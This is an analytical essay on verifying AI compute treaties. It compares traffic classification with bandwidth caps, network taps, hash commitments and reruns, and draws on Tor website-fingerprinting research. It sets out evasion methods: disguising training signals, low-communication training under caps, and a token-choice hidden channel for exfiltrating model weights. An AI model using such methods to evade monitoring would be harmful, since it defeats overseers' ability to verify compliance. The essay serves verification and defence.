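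Records from network taps are hard to interpret. At 100 gigabytes a second, a single tap would fill a one-terabyte drive in ten seconds, so the inspector has to take samples or process the data as it passes. It is harder still to establish from those records that the machines ran the declared program and nothing else, since the operator may have written the program to mislead. Baker and colleagues list this as an unsolved problem. They consider workload classification, which uses coarse measurements to determine whether a site is training or serving, a useful supplement that can't verify compliance by itself. They also leave open whether an operator could reproduce a job's expected physical signature while doing less work than the job requires.

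Scher and Thiergart rated the possible signals one by one. They called the list speculative, and the ratings are judgments they did not test by experiment.

| Signal | Why it might reveal training | How easily an operator could fake it, according to Scher and Thiergart |
|---|---|---|
| Bandwidth between groups of chips | Gradients need far more of it than tokens do | Could be difficult if inspectors enforce well-designed limits, though new training methods may get around them |
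| Many chips changing activity together | The start of a run can show up across a whole site | Probably easy, with a small loss of performance |
| How fully the chips are used | Training and serving often differ | Probably possible at medium cost, such as 20% |
| Power draw | It roughly follows how fully the chips are used | Much the same, and the link to chip use is uncertain |
| Number of chips on one job | Large training runs use thousands for many days | Easy, because a state can split a large job into harmless-looking ones |
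| Direction of data between chips | Training sends gradients backward through the model | Unclear |
| Precision of the numbers | Training may need higher precision | Unreliable even without faking, since developers have trained large models at low precision |
| Changes to the model in memory | Training keeps changing the parameters | Unclear, as is how to measure it |

Scher and Thiergart give only the first signal a good rating, and that rating depends on a limit that inspectors enforce. They do not extend it to an inspector who only watches the same traffic. They think several of the other measurements would be harder to fake if inspectors could first record known jobs at the site.

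Some later experiments support their caution. Kimpson and colleagues report that the classifier in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* identified training from the chips' own readings with 98.2% accuracy, but with only 43% to 87% accuracy on the hardest disguised jobs. Gargiulo and Kulp also assumed an operator who can change how a job runs, and tested four disguises against their power measurements. Their method withstood many disguises but not all. Because these results come from chip readings and power measurements, they don't establish how well an operator could disguise network traffic. They do confirm that high accuracy on undisguised jobs is weak evidence that a method would catch a determined cheater.

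The most explicit set of assumptions comes from Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, a report led by researchers at Oxford. They make four pessimistic assumptions so that their conclusions will hold up if conditions turn out badly:

- Developers will be able to spread the training of a large model over many sites with little loss of efficiency, so inspectors will have to cover small data centers too.
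- Algorithms may improve quickly, so that a given amount of computing produces much more capable models.
- Militaries and intelligence agencies will use AI for secret work.
- Treaties may have to cover even that secret work in detail.

The first two assumptions reduce the size of the activity an operator has to hide at any one site, and the other two reduce what the inspector can expect to see. Harack and colleagues still conclude that states could verify rules on data center computing after about five years of serious effort, although they can't today. One scheme they consider workable would use purpose-built checking hardware and a data center that both sides trust.

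None of these researchers would rest a treaty on passive traffic classification alone. Their agreement is some evidence against doing so, but it partly reflects the adversary they assumed. Most signals look weak against a state that has billions to spend and controls its whole supply chain, but the same signals might be good enough against a single company acting without its government's help.

### The cheater still has to train a model

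Padding web traffic doesn't damage the page the user wants. A cheating operator, however, wants the result of an enormous computation, so a disguise is useless if it spoils that computation or makes it take too long.

Training has minimum requirements. The chips have to store the model, its gradients and data about past updates, and they draw power for as long as the arithmetic takes. The machines also have to combine their updates at some point, or the operator ends up with many partly trained models instead of one good one.

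Training and serving millions of customers both take a great deal of energy and memory, so an inspector can infer cheating from high readings only if the operator can't explain them by permitted work. Communication distinguishes training from serving far better, but it is also the requirement an operator can reduce most. Scher and Thiergart estimate very roughly that existing low-communication training methods could together cut it by a factor of 10,000.

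Disguises also take up capacity. If an operator invents customers for its model, its chips have to answer their queries, which normally takes time away from training. Kimpson and colleagues argue more generally that an operator "cannot reshape its signal freely", because every change to the schedule makes training slower, less effective or both.

Only an extreme form of one of the eight kinds of disguise tested against the better detector worked. At its strongest, it hid training in up to 73% of five-minute recordings, although a full day of readings still exposed most such runs. The disguise did not slow the chips, but it made the training less effective. In small-scale experiments, the operator needed 93% to 267% more computing to get an equally good model. At those rates, a three-month run would take about six to eleven months on the same chips.

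Whether that is enough to deter anyone depends on the opponent. Kimpson and colleagues call hiding expensive, and most companies would agree. But the overhead is at most a factor of about four, far short of the hundredfold slowdown that Scher and Thiergart would like. The power readings were also simulated, the overhead figure came from small models, and the detector relies on a regular rhythm, so it would miss training without one. Still, the experiment estimates the overhead of at least one disguise, and the result is much higher than the 20% that Scher and Thiergart guessed for a related signal.

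Shavit describes the operator as a "covert adversary", one that may gain from breaking the rules but will do so only if it can still appear to comply. It can therefore use heavy padding only if it has a believable reason for the extra traffic, which rules out some of the strongest defenses in the web literature.

A data center operator also needs many people to keep the secret. Baker and colleagues counted 287 named contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4 and 529 to Meta's Llama 3. A secret project of that size would include hundreds of people who might talk, whereas a web user can install a browser that pads its traffic without anyone's help. This obstacle to secrecy will weaken as AI systems take over more of the engineering, and a state could restrict the secret to a small group that it watches closely.

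### Reinforcement learning

The earlier points about minimum communication apply best to pretraining. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, another program scores the attempts, and the developer adjusts the parameters to make the successful ones more likely. Producing the attempts is inference, which takes up much of the computing and generates the same kind of traffic as serving customers. Reinforcement learning also weakens the argument that invented demand wastes capacity, because the model's answers to the operator's own requests are part of the training.

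Scher and Thiergart similarly noted in 2024 that limits on communication might do little to slow developers if they came to use most of their computing to generate training data with models. The online essay *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* argues that such limits might hardly slow reinforcement learning even now, but that stricter checks on what the chips compute and store would probably slow it.

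The remaining traffic depends heavily on how often the machines that produce the attempts receive a new version of the model. A full copy of DeepSeek-R1 contains as much data as a node would send and receive in nearly eleven days of serving, on the estimates used earlier. The average traffic from those copies alone would then be:

| How often a node receives a full copy | Traffic compared with ordinary serving |
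|---|---|
| Every five minutes | About 3,100 times as much |
| Every hour | About 260 times as much |
| Every day | About 11 times as much |

The corresponding figure for pretraining was about 100,000. Reinforcement learning could therefore close most of the gap and still leave a difference that a byte counter would detect. This calculation leaves out the gradients exchanged by the machines that compute the updates, which would add to the traffic in their part of the site. It also assumes the operator sends every parameter uncompressed. Smaller or less frequent updates would lower the figures further, perhaps to a level that an inspector could not distinguish from normal variation in serving.

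The copies would also look less suspicious than gradients because they travel mostly in one direction, as they do when an honest operator loads a new model. An inspector would have to work out how often a site that only serves customers needs to reload its models, which depends on how many models it offers and how often it switches between them.

How much this matters depends on what the treaty prohibits. Reinforcement learning normally starts from a pretrained model. If the treaty prohibits only pretraining large new models, a cheater still has to do the pretraining, which produces the most distinctive traffic. If it also restricts improving existing models, inspectors will have to detect reinforcement learning, and passive traffic analysis is much less likely to be enough.

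## The case for limiting or checking traffic instead of classifying it

An inspector who can only watch traffic has to recognize training by its pattern, which the operator can alter. If inspectors have access to the building, a treaty could instead limit how much data leaves each group of chips, which would make a large training run impractically slow however the operator disguised it. It could also require the operator to store everything its machines send and to show, when asked, what work produced it. An eavesdropper on Tor can't impose either requirement, so research on padding and classifiers is a poor guide to how well these methods would work.

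### Capping what leaves a pod

Scher and Thiergart worked out how inspectors could enforce a bandwidth cap with equipment they can check by eye. The operator would divide its chips into pods of about 128. A physical switch at each pod's boundary would allow either the normal 400 gigabits a second or about 1 megabit a second. Cameras and occasional visits would confirm the switch's position and reveal any extra cables. Scher and Thiergart also suggest a metal enclosure around each pod to block radio, since a hidden wireless link about as fast as a 5G phone connection could be enough for some kinds of distributed training.

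One megabit a second is 125 kilobytes a second, somewhat more than the estimated 85 kilobytes a second a pod needs to serve text. It is far too slow for ordinary training. The gradients for Llama 3.1 405B come to about 812 gigabytes per step, which would take 75 days to leave the pod at that rate. A step in Meta's training run took an estimated six seconds or so. Even the hundredfold slowdown that Scher and Thiergart aim for would stretch a three-month run to 25 years.

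A cap also doesn't depend on the operator's records. If it holds, the pod cannot usefully take part in a large parallel run, whatever work the operator reports. An operator could instead try to prove its innocence by listing all the work its chips did, but the list would have to match the total operations the chips performed, and chips often repeat operations to save memory. A run listed at 10²⁵ operations may really have taken 1.5 × 10²⁵, and a cheater could hide other work in the difference.

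### A test on four chips

Sarbakysh and Moskvin tried the idea on real hardware in July 2026. They connected two nodes, each with two NVIDIA A100 chips, by a single 100-gigabit Ethernet link. They trained two small language models on these nodes in the ordinary way, then ran programs that answered text questions, drew images and generated five-second videos. A program on each node recorded the traffic every 15 seconds.

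| Workload | Traffic between the nodes |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 2,000 to 3,000 MB/s |
| Low-communication training | Almost none, with spikes of 150 to 200 MB/s |
| Image generation | Peaks of about 0.7 MB/s |
| Serving text | About 0.01 MB/s |
| Proposed limit | 1 MB/s |

Sarbakysh and Moskvin included images and video because these are much bulkier than text and might have broken any limit low enough to stop training. Video needed less traffic than images because the chips computed for longer between transfers. Images stayed only slightly under the limit, even though the node was producing just one every two seconds, and faster chips would produce more. Sarbakysh and Moskvin also propose an alarm for any node that sends more than 2 GB in an hour. A node that sustained the peak image rate for an hour would trigger it by sending 2.5 GB. They accept that operators with unusual workloads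 would have to negotiate their own limits.

The low-communication test used DiLoCo, a well-known method. With 500 steps between exchanges, total traffic fell from over 10 TB to about 100 GB. The alarm still detected the training easily, because each exchange produced a spike more than 10,000 times the level of text serving.

Detecting a run is easier than stopping it, however. The link in this test was allowed to carry the spikes. Sarbakysh and Moskvin expect a hard limit of 1 MB/s to keep prohibited runs from finishing in a reasonable time. They don't give a figure for DiLoCo, but their measurements allow a rough estimate. The disguised run's 100 GB would take about 28 hours to send at 1 MB/s. Ordinary training moved its 10 TB in roughly an hour and a half, so the cap would have made the disguised run about 20 times slower than an open one, well short of the hundredfold goal. The cap would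 slow larger models more, because they have more data to exchange.

The test was also small, using models that fit on one or two chips. Companies often serve a single large model across many nodes, which requires the nodes to exchange data. Sarbakysh and Moskvin say they don't know whether serving at a leading company would stay under such a limit. They also didn't test the short experiments that take up much of a developer's computing, or non-AI uses such as weather simulation.

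### A looser cap with a random router

*Traffic Shaping for Workload Classification*, from the company Lucid Computing, proposes a much looser cap. Nobody has built the design or tried to defeat it, and the company says that Anthropic's AI tool Claude generated the analysis behind its estimates.

Each pod would be a rack of 72 chips, just large enough to serve the biggest permitted model, which the company assumes has 6 trillion parameters. The cap would be 1 gigabit a second (125 MB/s) in each direction, averaged over a minute. That is at least twice the traffic the company expects from the heaviest legitimate use, in which customers send many images.

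The company claims that training a model ten times larger under these rules would take at least 350 times as many chips, or 350 times as long. The cap accounts for only part of this. Training needs several times more memory per parameter than serving does, so one pod would have only between 1/71 and 1/36 of the memory needed to train a 60-trillion-parameter model. DiLoCo normally assumes that each group of machines holds a whole copy of the model. Here the cheater would have to split every copy across many pods and send intermediate results for every token over the capped links.

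The router makes those links harder to use. Pods could not contact each other directly. They could receive data only in the form of customer requests, and the router would send each request to a random pod. A result meant for the pod with the next part of the model would usually reach the wrong one, where it would also use up some of that pod's allowance. The company combines these effects in one formula:

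slowdown ≥ τ × 2(S − 1) × b / (f × β)

Here τ is the number of tokens a pod could process each second without restrictions (12,000), S is the number of pods that share one copy of the model (16), b is the number of bytes that pass from one pod to the next for each token (about 8,200 after fourfold compression), f is the share of pods where a delivery is useful (1/16), and β is the cap (125 million bytes a second). The values in parentheses rest on assumptions that favor the cheater. The factor 2(S − 1) is there because each token's data travels through all the pods and back. The slowdown comes to about 375, which the company rounds down.

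The result depends heavily on f. If the operator could choose which pods sit behind each router, f could rise to 1 and the slowdown could fall to about 25. Lucid Computing therefore recommends that auditors assign pods to routers at random and reshuffle them regularly. The cap matters as much, since a limit of 10 gigabits would divide every estimate by ten.

The table puts the caps in the same units so they are easier to compare. Its second-to-last row gives the time it would take to send one full set of updates (1.342 TB) for a model the size of DeepSeek-R1.

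| | Scher and Thiergart's example | Sarbakysh and Moskvin's test | Lucid Computing's design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cap | 0.125 MB/s | 1 MB/s | 125 MB/s |
| Chips behind the cap | 128 | 2 | 72 |
| Allowance per chip | 0.001 MB/s | 0.5 MB/s | 1.7 MB/s |
| Time to send 1.342 TB | 124 days | 15.5 days | 3 hours |
| Status | Worked example | Tested on four chips | Unbuilt |

Lucid Computing's cap is 125 times looser than the one in the test, but most of the difference is due to the size of the pod, and per chip the cap is only about 3.5 times looser. An inspector could not simply apply the 1 MB/s limit to a larger node, because Sarbakysh and Moskvin estimate that 72 chips serving text at full speed need about 1.4 MB/s.

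The loose cap is much weaker against smaller models. Lucid Computing claims that the cap and router would keep the training of a model that fits in one pod from spreading efficiently over many pods, though it doesn't claim to prevent such training altogether. That looks too optimistic for low-communication training. A pod has enough memory to train a model the size of DeepSeek-R1. If it trained alone for 500 steps of ten seconds each, or 1.4 hours, it would then need three hours to send its update and another three to receive the average. Compressing these transfers to a quarter of their size, which the company's analysis lists among published techniques, would cut each one to 45 minutes. Random routing would hardly matter, because every pod needs the same average. The run would then take about twice as long as an unrestricted one, rather than hundreds of times as long. The design may work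 for a treaty that prohibits only models much larger than today's, but it would do little to enforce a lower threshold.

### How a cap changes padding

Padding protects a web user by adding dummy data. Under a traffic limit, each dummy byte takes the place of a byte that training needs, so padding slows down the run it was supposed to hide. Even if an operator hid the traffic pattern completely by keeping every link exactly at the limit all day, much as the Tamaraw defense would, the inspector wouldn't need the pattern, because the limit applies whatever the bytes are.

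A cheater therefore gains by sending less, which the lower limit proved by Cai and colleagues doesn't cover. The effect of a cap depends on how little data a training run needs to send, which is a question about machine learning, not disguise.

If the inspector checks only that total traffic stays under the limit, a cheater can use any unused allowance without disguise. Text serving took up about 1% of the limit in the four-chip test, and Lucid Computing estimates that even a very busy pod would use only about 5% of its limit for incoming text. A tighter limit leaves less to exploit but will restrict legitimate work sooner if customers start to send images. Scher and Thiergart suggest separate limits for incoming and outgoing data, suited to each pod's declared work. For example, a pod that generates long answers sends data out slowly, so it needs only a very low outgoing limit.

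### What a cap can miss

Honest operators would break a strict cap every time they loaded a model. In the four-chip test, loading was the only part of serving that exceeded 1 MB/s. At that rate, DeepSeek-R1 would take about eight days to load, even at one byte per parameter. Scher and Thiergart would let the operator turn the switch to full speed perhaps once every 48 hours. A cheater could use the same full-speed period to synchronize a training run, since sending a complete set of gradients would then take less than a minute. But at ten seconds per step, the exchanges would be about 17,000 steps apart, and the four-chip test tried no gap longer than 500 steps.

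Lifting the cap only for incoming data would be safer, because a pod that cannot send its updates out cannot contribute to an average. Sarbakysh and Moskvin also suggest that models could go to a server the inspector trusts, which would check them before passing them on.

Some training needs little communication. Developers often adapt a finished model by training only a small fraction of its parameters, a method called LoRA. Sarbakysh and Moskvin name this and reinforcement learning as possible gaps but did not test either. If a developer trained 0.1% of the parameters of DeepSeek-R1 and synchronized every ten seconds, each node would send about 134 MB/s, far above the limit in the four-chip test but only slightly above Lucid Computing's. If the whole job fitted inside one pod, no cap would affect it. This objection is serious if the treaty restricts improvements to existing models, but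 minor if it restricts only the training of new ones.

Better low-communication methods are a greater danger, because they could make large-scale pretraining possible under a cap. Sarbakysh and Moskvin tested only a basic version of DiLoCo, and they note that newer methods may need much less traffic. Scher and Thiergart roughly estimate a 10,000-fold reduction, which would cut DeepSeek-R1's gradient traffic from 134 GB/s to about 13 MB/s. A 1 MB/s cap would still slow the run by a factor of about 13, but Lucid Computing's cap wouldn't slow it at all. Whoever sets the limit would have to keep up with research on training methods, some of which might be secret.

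Finally, a cap is only as reliable as the equipment that enforces it. The four-chip prototype covered only the main network connections, and the operator could easily falsify its readings. Sarbakysh and Moskvin suggest that a security chip could sign the readings, but Baker and colleagues found that individual researchers on small budgets have repeatedly broken leading companies' hardware security.

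Separate equipment would be more convincing. Scher and Thiergart's switch is one example, and Sarbakysh and Moskvin report that the engineering firm Amodo has built a prototype limiter on network cards with their own processors. Lucid Computing suggests that each side could build its own limiter and connect the two in series. The stricter limit would then always apply, so a cheating operator would have to defeat the inspector's device as well as its own. Limiters would not help if data could leave by another route, such as a hidden radio, so caps also need physical security.

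### Recording traffic and checking it later

A cap takes no account of what the data is. Network taps can record it for later checks, though most of the published detail on how this would work comes from one researcher and a few collaborators. Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working paper from MIRI, follows a single customer's request through the process:

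1. The request reaches the chips over a link with a tap on it, and the answer leaves the same way. To the tap, both are part of one stream of bytes, mixed with file transfers, remote logins and other customers' traffic.
2. The tap computes a hash for each group of packets without interpreting their contents.
3. The hashes go to the inspector over an optical fiber that splits in two, so that the operator receives the same signal. Each hash is a commitment that holds the operator to that data. The operator computes the hashes from its own copy of the traffic to make sure that the tap isn't sending out anything else.
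4. The operator stores the data and keeps a list of the jobs it came from.
5. Later, perhaps months later, the inspector picks some hashes at random and demands the data behind them.
6. The operator feeds that data, and the details of the job, into a small group of computers that stand inside the facility but have no outside connection except for the inspector's demands and the final verdict. These check that the data produces the right hashes.
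7. The computers rerun the declared job and compare the result with the recorded traffic. They also check whether the job was training or serving, and whether the model was a permitted one.
8. At least three computers do this independently, one trusted by the operator, one by the inspector and one by a third party. If they agree, they release a short verdict. The inspector never sees the data.

An operator that cannot produce matching data has failed the check outright. If the rerun gives a different result, the parties have to investigate, because the operator may have lied about the job or there may have been a technical fault. They also have to investigate if the three computers disagree. Cankaya does not say what an investigation would involve, but warns that an inspector who treated every software fault as a violation would soon destroy the agreement.

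The inspector needs to rerun only a small sample. If a fraction p of the records is false and the inspector checks n of them at random, the probability of finding at least one false record is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Cankaya and colleagues calculate that if one record in a thousand is false, 3,200 checks have a 96% chance of finding at least one false record. The number of checks needed doesn't grow with the size of the data center. The calculation assumes that checking a false record always exposes it. Baker and colleagues warn that an operator might be able to fake results that pass a simple rerun even though it never computed them, so the inspector would need further tests.

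Storage is affordable. For a site with 100,000 chips, Cankaya and colleagues estimate the operator's share of the stored data at up to 1,260 petabytes a year. That much disk space would cost about €22.5 million, less than 1% of the cost of the data center. They expect that better data formats could reduce the volume by several orders of magnitude.

### The gateway at the edge of the site

Recorded data can still contain hidden messages. An operator could encode information in exactly when packets leave, or in parts of a packet that don't affect its contents. Rerunning the job would not expose these messages because the job didn't create them. Cankaya and colleagues designed their Secure Gateway Device to remove such messages before the traffic leaves the site.

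The device would sit between the chips and the outside world, at a point where customers' requests are no longer encrypted. It would set unused padding bits to zero. Some header fields must be unpredictable so that an outsider can't hijack the connection, and the device would fill these with random numbers that neither the operator nor the inspector controls. Each would commit to a number before seeing the other's, and the device would combine the two. It would also hold packets briefly, for example for 10 milliseconds, and release them on a fixed schedule.

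That last step closely resembles what BuFLO and Tamaraw do for web users, who accept the overhead of a fixed traffic schedule to hide their activity from an observer. In the gateway, the inspector imposes the schedule to prevent the operator from hiding messages.

Neither party has to trust the other's electronics, because each uses optical splitters to watch what the other's device receives and sends. *Catching misreporting about ML hardware use, Part III* (Cankaya) explains that the simplest splitter is two strands of glass fused together, which is easy to inspect because it has no chip or software. By comparison, nuclear arms control researchers spent three decades working on electronics that both sides could trust, and succeeded only with very simple chips.

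The gateway has two large gaps. It makes the results of secret work hard to export but doesn't prevent the work itself, since gradient traffic can stay inside the building. It also can't clean up incoming data, because customers may send almost anything.

The first gap would be smaller if inspectors put taps around each pod instead of around the whole site. Cankaya's working paper considers pods of a few hundred chips for facilities that only serve models. Training across several such pods would send gradients through the taps, and the operator would have to explain them. Taps between individual chips would reveal more, but Baker and colleagues expect manufacturers would first have to redesign some of the hardware around the chips.

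So far, Cankaya and colleagues have tested the gateway only in simulation. Their program handled about 39 megabits a second, but they estimate that a site with 100,000 chips could send out 320 gigabits a second. They argue that existing hardware can handle that rate, since commercial devices already record and process traffic at such speeds for stock exchanges and military networks. But nobody has yet combined the parts and had a skilled team attack the result.

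### Padding that the operator has to explain

Commitments let the inspector pick any part of the stream and demand to know which job produced it, which a web observer can't do. If the operator added random bytes to disguise a training run, it would have to name a declared job that generates exactly those bytes. It couldn't swap in more convincing data later, because the hash would no longer match.

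Cover traffic is harder to rule out, because if a permitted model answers invented customers, a rerun would confirm that the answers are real. Outside reinforcement learning, though, producing those answers still takes chip time away from training. The inspector can also rerun a sample to estimate how much computing the declared jobs needed, then compare that with what the chips could have done.

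An operator might also hide data among traffic that no AI job explains. Cankaya points out that much of what crosses these links has nothing to do with training or serving, and asks other engineers how fully an operator could account for the traffic. If a few percent of honest traffic has no explanation, a cheater could hide data in a share that size. If a cap also applies, the same percentage amounts to less data.

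### Rerunning a job exactly

All of this depends on getting the same answer when a computation is rerun, and AI chips often don't give it. They round numbers as they add them, so the order of the additions slightly changes the total. That order can depend on how many requests the chip is handling at the time. When a model's two best choices for the next word are nearly tied, this small difference can change which one it picks.

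If the inspector tolerates such differences, the operator can encode a hidden message by choosing between nearly tied tokens. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that about 0.1 bits per token would get past a rerun that allows for rounding. A site with 200,000 chips might produce 400 million tokens a second, so the hidden channel would carry 40 megabits a second, enough to smuggle out a one-terabyte model in under three days. This worst case assumes that the site runs at full capacity and the operator controls every answer. Still, the channel is by far the largest leak they found. Faked hardware failures would carry about one kilobit a day.

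Cankaya argues that operators can solve the problem by keeping better records. The inspector would need to know the type of chip, the exact model, the software versions and how the work was divided among the chips, all of which stay fixed while the system runs. The number of requests handled together changes, but it is a single number that the operator can log each time. DeepSeek has also released software whose results don't depend on that number, with little apparent loss of speed.

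The inspector could then rerun the work on the same type of chip, or imitate the chip's arithmetic in software if it didn't trust the hardware. Cankaya has done this in software for a model with 4 billion parameters, using a program not yet optimized for speed. One expert told Baker and colleagues that emulating an AI chip costs about 10,000 times as much as using a real one, and is practical only on a very small scale. Random sampling keeps the scale small, but whether that scale is small enough depends on how many checks the treaty requires and how large each one is.

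Lucid Computing cites these difficulties as a reason to start with caps, which need no reruns and no access to models or customer data. But developers would have to reorganize how they serve models. For example, a pod could no longer browse the web or run code itself, so other machines would have to do this and send the results back as new requests. The company describes its cap as a first phase. It would later add taps and recomputation to cover the fine-tuning and reinforcement learning that fit inside a single pod.

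## Does laboratory accuracy carry over to an inspected facility?

In most website-fingerprinting experiments, the researchers record the training and test examples themselves, with the same software, on the same network and within a few days. An observer in the field has to classify traffic from people who browse differently, on other machines, weeks later. Several studies have measured the resulting loss of accuracy, which is often large. An inspector at a data center would avoid some of this loss, because the equipment stays in place and the operator can be required to declare its software. But only the operator can supply examples of honest work at full scale, a problem that web observers mostly avoid.

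### Early doubts and the first measurements

Tor's developers raised some of the earliest objections in *A Critique of Website Traffic Fingerprinting Attacks*. They argued that a classifier gets worse as the number of possible pages grows, and that the published tests covered only a tiny part of the web. Even a single page has at least eight common traffic patterns, depending on whether the browser has stored parts of it from an earlier visit, runs its scripts and blocks its advertisements. If an innocent page resembles a monitored one, the classifier will flag it on every visit, so watching for longer doesn't average out the error.

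The Tor Project expected light defenses to keep website fingerprinting impractical. Later classifiers beat most light defenses, but mainly in the kind of laboratory tests the project had criticized, so those results don't settle whether light defenses are enough in practice.

The critique contained no new experiments, but Juarez and colleagues supplied some in 2014. They trained a classifier on the home pages of 100 popular sites, then tested it on sets of recordings that each differed from the training examples in one main respect.

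| What differed in the test | Accuracy with matching conditions | Accuracy after the change |
|---|---|---|
| A second page was loading in the background | 77% | 8% to 10% |
| Slightly newer browser (version 3.5 to 3.5.2.1) | 76% | 72% |
| Much older browser (version 3.5.2.1 to 2.4.7) | 80% | 7% |
| Connection in New York instead of Singapore | 76% | 69% |
| Connection in New York instead of Leuven, Belgium | 67% | 9% |

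The result for the second page is worse than it looks, because the researchers counted an answer as correct if it named either page. The two location results suggest that distance was not the main problem. The machines in Singapore and New York were in one company's data centers, while the machine in Leuven was on a university network. Juarez and colleagues think that similar connections at the two data centers helped the classifier.

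Old training data lowered accuracy just as much. Accuracy fell below 50% in less than ten days because pages change. For example, when Google decorated its German home page for Valentine's Day, the page's traffic sizes split into two clearly separate groups.

In a final test, the researchers loaded a sample of pages from three people's browsing logs. When a page belonged to a site the classifier had been trained on, it identified the site correctly in only 15%, 16% and 1% of cases for the three people. One likely reason is that people spend much of their time on pages other than the home page.

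### Tests with real users

These were old classifiers, and the researchers had still made every recording with a script. *Online Website Fingerprinting* (Cherubin, Jansen and Troncoso, 2022) was the first study to test the technique on genuine Tor traffic. Labelling such traffic had always been difficult because an observer near the user cannot see which site is being visited. The last relay on the route, called the exit, can identify the site because it has to look up the domain name. Cherubin and colleagues ran an exit relay, replaced each domain name with a code to protect users, and trained a classifier on the labelled traffic as it arrived. The classifier predicted the site for each new visit before it received the label.

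The data covered 3.9 million visits to about 671,000 sites over one week. The attack's accuracy exceeded 95% when identifying five popular sites, but stayed below 80% with 25 sites and below 60% with 100.

Accuracy varied widely between sites, which the averages don't show. For 45 of the 95 most popular sites in the test, the classifier missed fewer than a quarter of the visits, but for 11 it missed more than three-quarters. On a second list of 307 sites, which included less popular ones, it missed more than three-quarters of the visits to 262. The average accuracy on that list still looked respectable because the classifier almost always recognized one very busy site, perhaps the one Tor's browser contacts for updates.

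Cherubin and colleagues also compared scripted and real training data. They scored each classifier by its average precision, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines precision across all thresholds. On the five sites with the best results, a classifier trained on scripted visits scored 0.03 against real traffic, while one trained on real visits scored 0.52. Part of this gap may be due to the small amount of scripted data, since the script loaded each page only ten times.

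Jansen, Wails and Johnson (2024), in *A Measurement of Genuine Tor Traces for Realistic Website Fingerprinting*, show that scripted browsing bears little resemblance to real browsing. They recorded 13.9 million Tor connections at exit relays over 13 weeks. Half of the connections carried no more than about 10 kilobytes, while over 90% of web pages are larger than 450 kilobytes, so most connections probably never loaded a full page. About 80% of the 1.1 million domains appeared only once, and an observer who relied on such recordings would have only one example of each of those domains.

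Shadbeh and colleagues argue that the 2022 test handicapped the observer. Its classifier learned from exit traffic, which differs slightly from what an observer sees near the user. It also had to treat all the pages of a site as one category, and had as few as ten examples of some sites. A real observer could avoid all three problems by visiting the monitored pages itself, as Shadbeh and colleagues did. Their best classifier did well at rejecting background traffic from real Tor users. But their test visits to the monitored pages were scripted too, so it is still unknown whether a classifier can recognize real visits to those pages.

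In *Redefining Website Fingerprinting Attacks with Multi-Agent LLMs*, Song, Mekala and colleagues (2026) tested something close to that. They paid 30 people to browse 20 modern sites, such as YouTube, Amazon and Reddit, for more than 100 hours in total. They also recorded a scripted browser on the same sites. They then measured how well nine classifiers could identify the site from 5,000 consecutive packets, with no information about where a page load began.

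The nine classifiers reached up to 98% accuracy when trained and tested on scripted browsing. When they were trained on scripted browsing but tested on people's browsing, all nine scored below 10% according to the paper's abstract, or below 15% according to its introduction. Training on people's browsing raised accuracy to between 75% and 80%, but it dropped by over 30% for a person whose browsing was not in the training data. A script that only follows links does not reproduce the way people scroll, search and watch videos, or stay on one page for over ten minutes, as they did in more than 60% of sessions.

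Song and colleagues then had AI agents browse the sites as different kinds of people, such as a bargain hunter or a first-time visitor. The same classifiers, trained on the agents' traffic, scored in the 80% range on traffic from real people, so the original failure was mostly due to the training data.

*Beyond a Single Perspective* (Deng, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a broader comparison, tested eleven classifiers under six kinds of realistic conditions and found none that did well in all of them. Robust Fingerprinting, which counts packets in short time slots, held up best over time, averaging 69% on recordings made up to 16 months after its training data. But when several pages loaded at once, only about 3% of its guesses were right, compared with 64% for a classifier designed for that situation. On genuine exit-relay traffic, the best precision was 50% when monitored and other visits were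 equally common, and 36% when other visits were five times as common.

Those last figures are far below the 96% precision that Shadbeh and colleagues reached with ten times as many other visits. The main difference is again in the examples. Deng and colleagues used genuine visits labelled only by domain, about 100 for each site, while Shadbeh and colleagues used scripted visits to exact pages for both training and testing. The studies suggest that high laboratory accuracy can carry over to the field if the training examples closely resemble the traffic the observer will see, but can fall sharply otherwise.

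### Which losses would remain in a data center

None of these researchers studied data centers, so the rest of this comparison is inference from the causes they identified.

**Location and hardware** should cause much less trouble. Song, Fan and colleagues (2024), in *Seamless Website Fingerprinting in Multiple Environments*, found that accuracy drops if the training data lacks variety in network location, network performance and the power of users' computers. An inspector has one facility to recognize, its cables stay in place, and the inspector can count its chips.

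The problem returns if the inspector trains a classifier on a test cluster and then uses it at the facility. Shadbeh and colleagues trained classifiers on page loads from Australia and tested them on loads from Canada, which reached the relay about 150 milliseconds sooner. Robust Fingerprinting detected 3% of monitored visits, compared with 97% when its training data came from both countries. The time slots in which it counted traffic were much shorter than the difference in delay, and it improved greatly when the researchers made them longer than 150 milliseconds. A classifier that used only the order of packets, not their timing, still detected 92%. An inspector who moves a classifier from one site to another should therefore count traffic over long intervals and train on recordings from several sites.

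**Software versions** are a smaller problem for an inspector, who can require the operator to declare them. In the 2014 tests, a minor browser update lowered accuracy by four percentage points, while switching between two very different versions lowered it by over 70. If serving software behaves similarly, minor updates would reduce accuracy only slightly, but the inspector would need new recordings after each major change.

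Finding the start of an activity matters little in a facility under continuous observation, because a large training run lasts for weeks. But the inspector has to monitor the right cables. Tor now often splits a user's traffic between two routes, and Shadbeh and colleagues measured how this affects fingerprinting from a guard (the first relay on a route) that carries only one of them. In about 65% of page loads, the guard received less than half of the traffic. Their best classifier detected 92% of monitored visits before Tor introduced splitting and 29% in a similar test afterwards. An inspector who taps only some of a data center's links could have just as little information to work with.

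Mixed workloads are like a second browser tab. Two web pages obscure each other because they usually involve similar amounts of data, but ordinary pretraining moves far too much data for text serving to obscure it. Mixing is a bigger problem when the two activities move more similar amounts of data, as with reinforcement learning, low-communication training or a small fine-tuning job (further training of a finished model) beside a busy image generator. The inspector could reduce the problem by requiring the operator to keep different kinds of work on different machines.

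**The number of categories** favors the inspector, who has to recognize a few kinds of work instead of hundreds of websites. But having few categories does not guarantee accuracy. Cherubin and colleagues tested ten random sets of five sites, and average precision in the six best sets ranged from 0.02 to 0.52, depending mostly on how distinctive the sites were. Among AI workloads, pretraining is very distinctive, but some other kinds of training are not.

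**Change over time** is the loss most likely to remain. Newer classifiers age more slowly than those of 2014, but they still age. Shadbeh and colleagues trained Robust Fingerprinting once and tested it again later, on the same network:

| Time since training | Monitored visits detected | Precision, with ten other visits for each monitored one |
|---|---|---|
| None | 96% | 99% |
| Two months | 88% | 94% |
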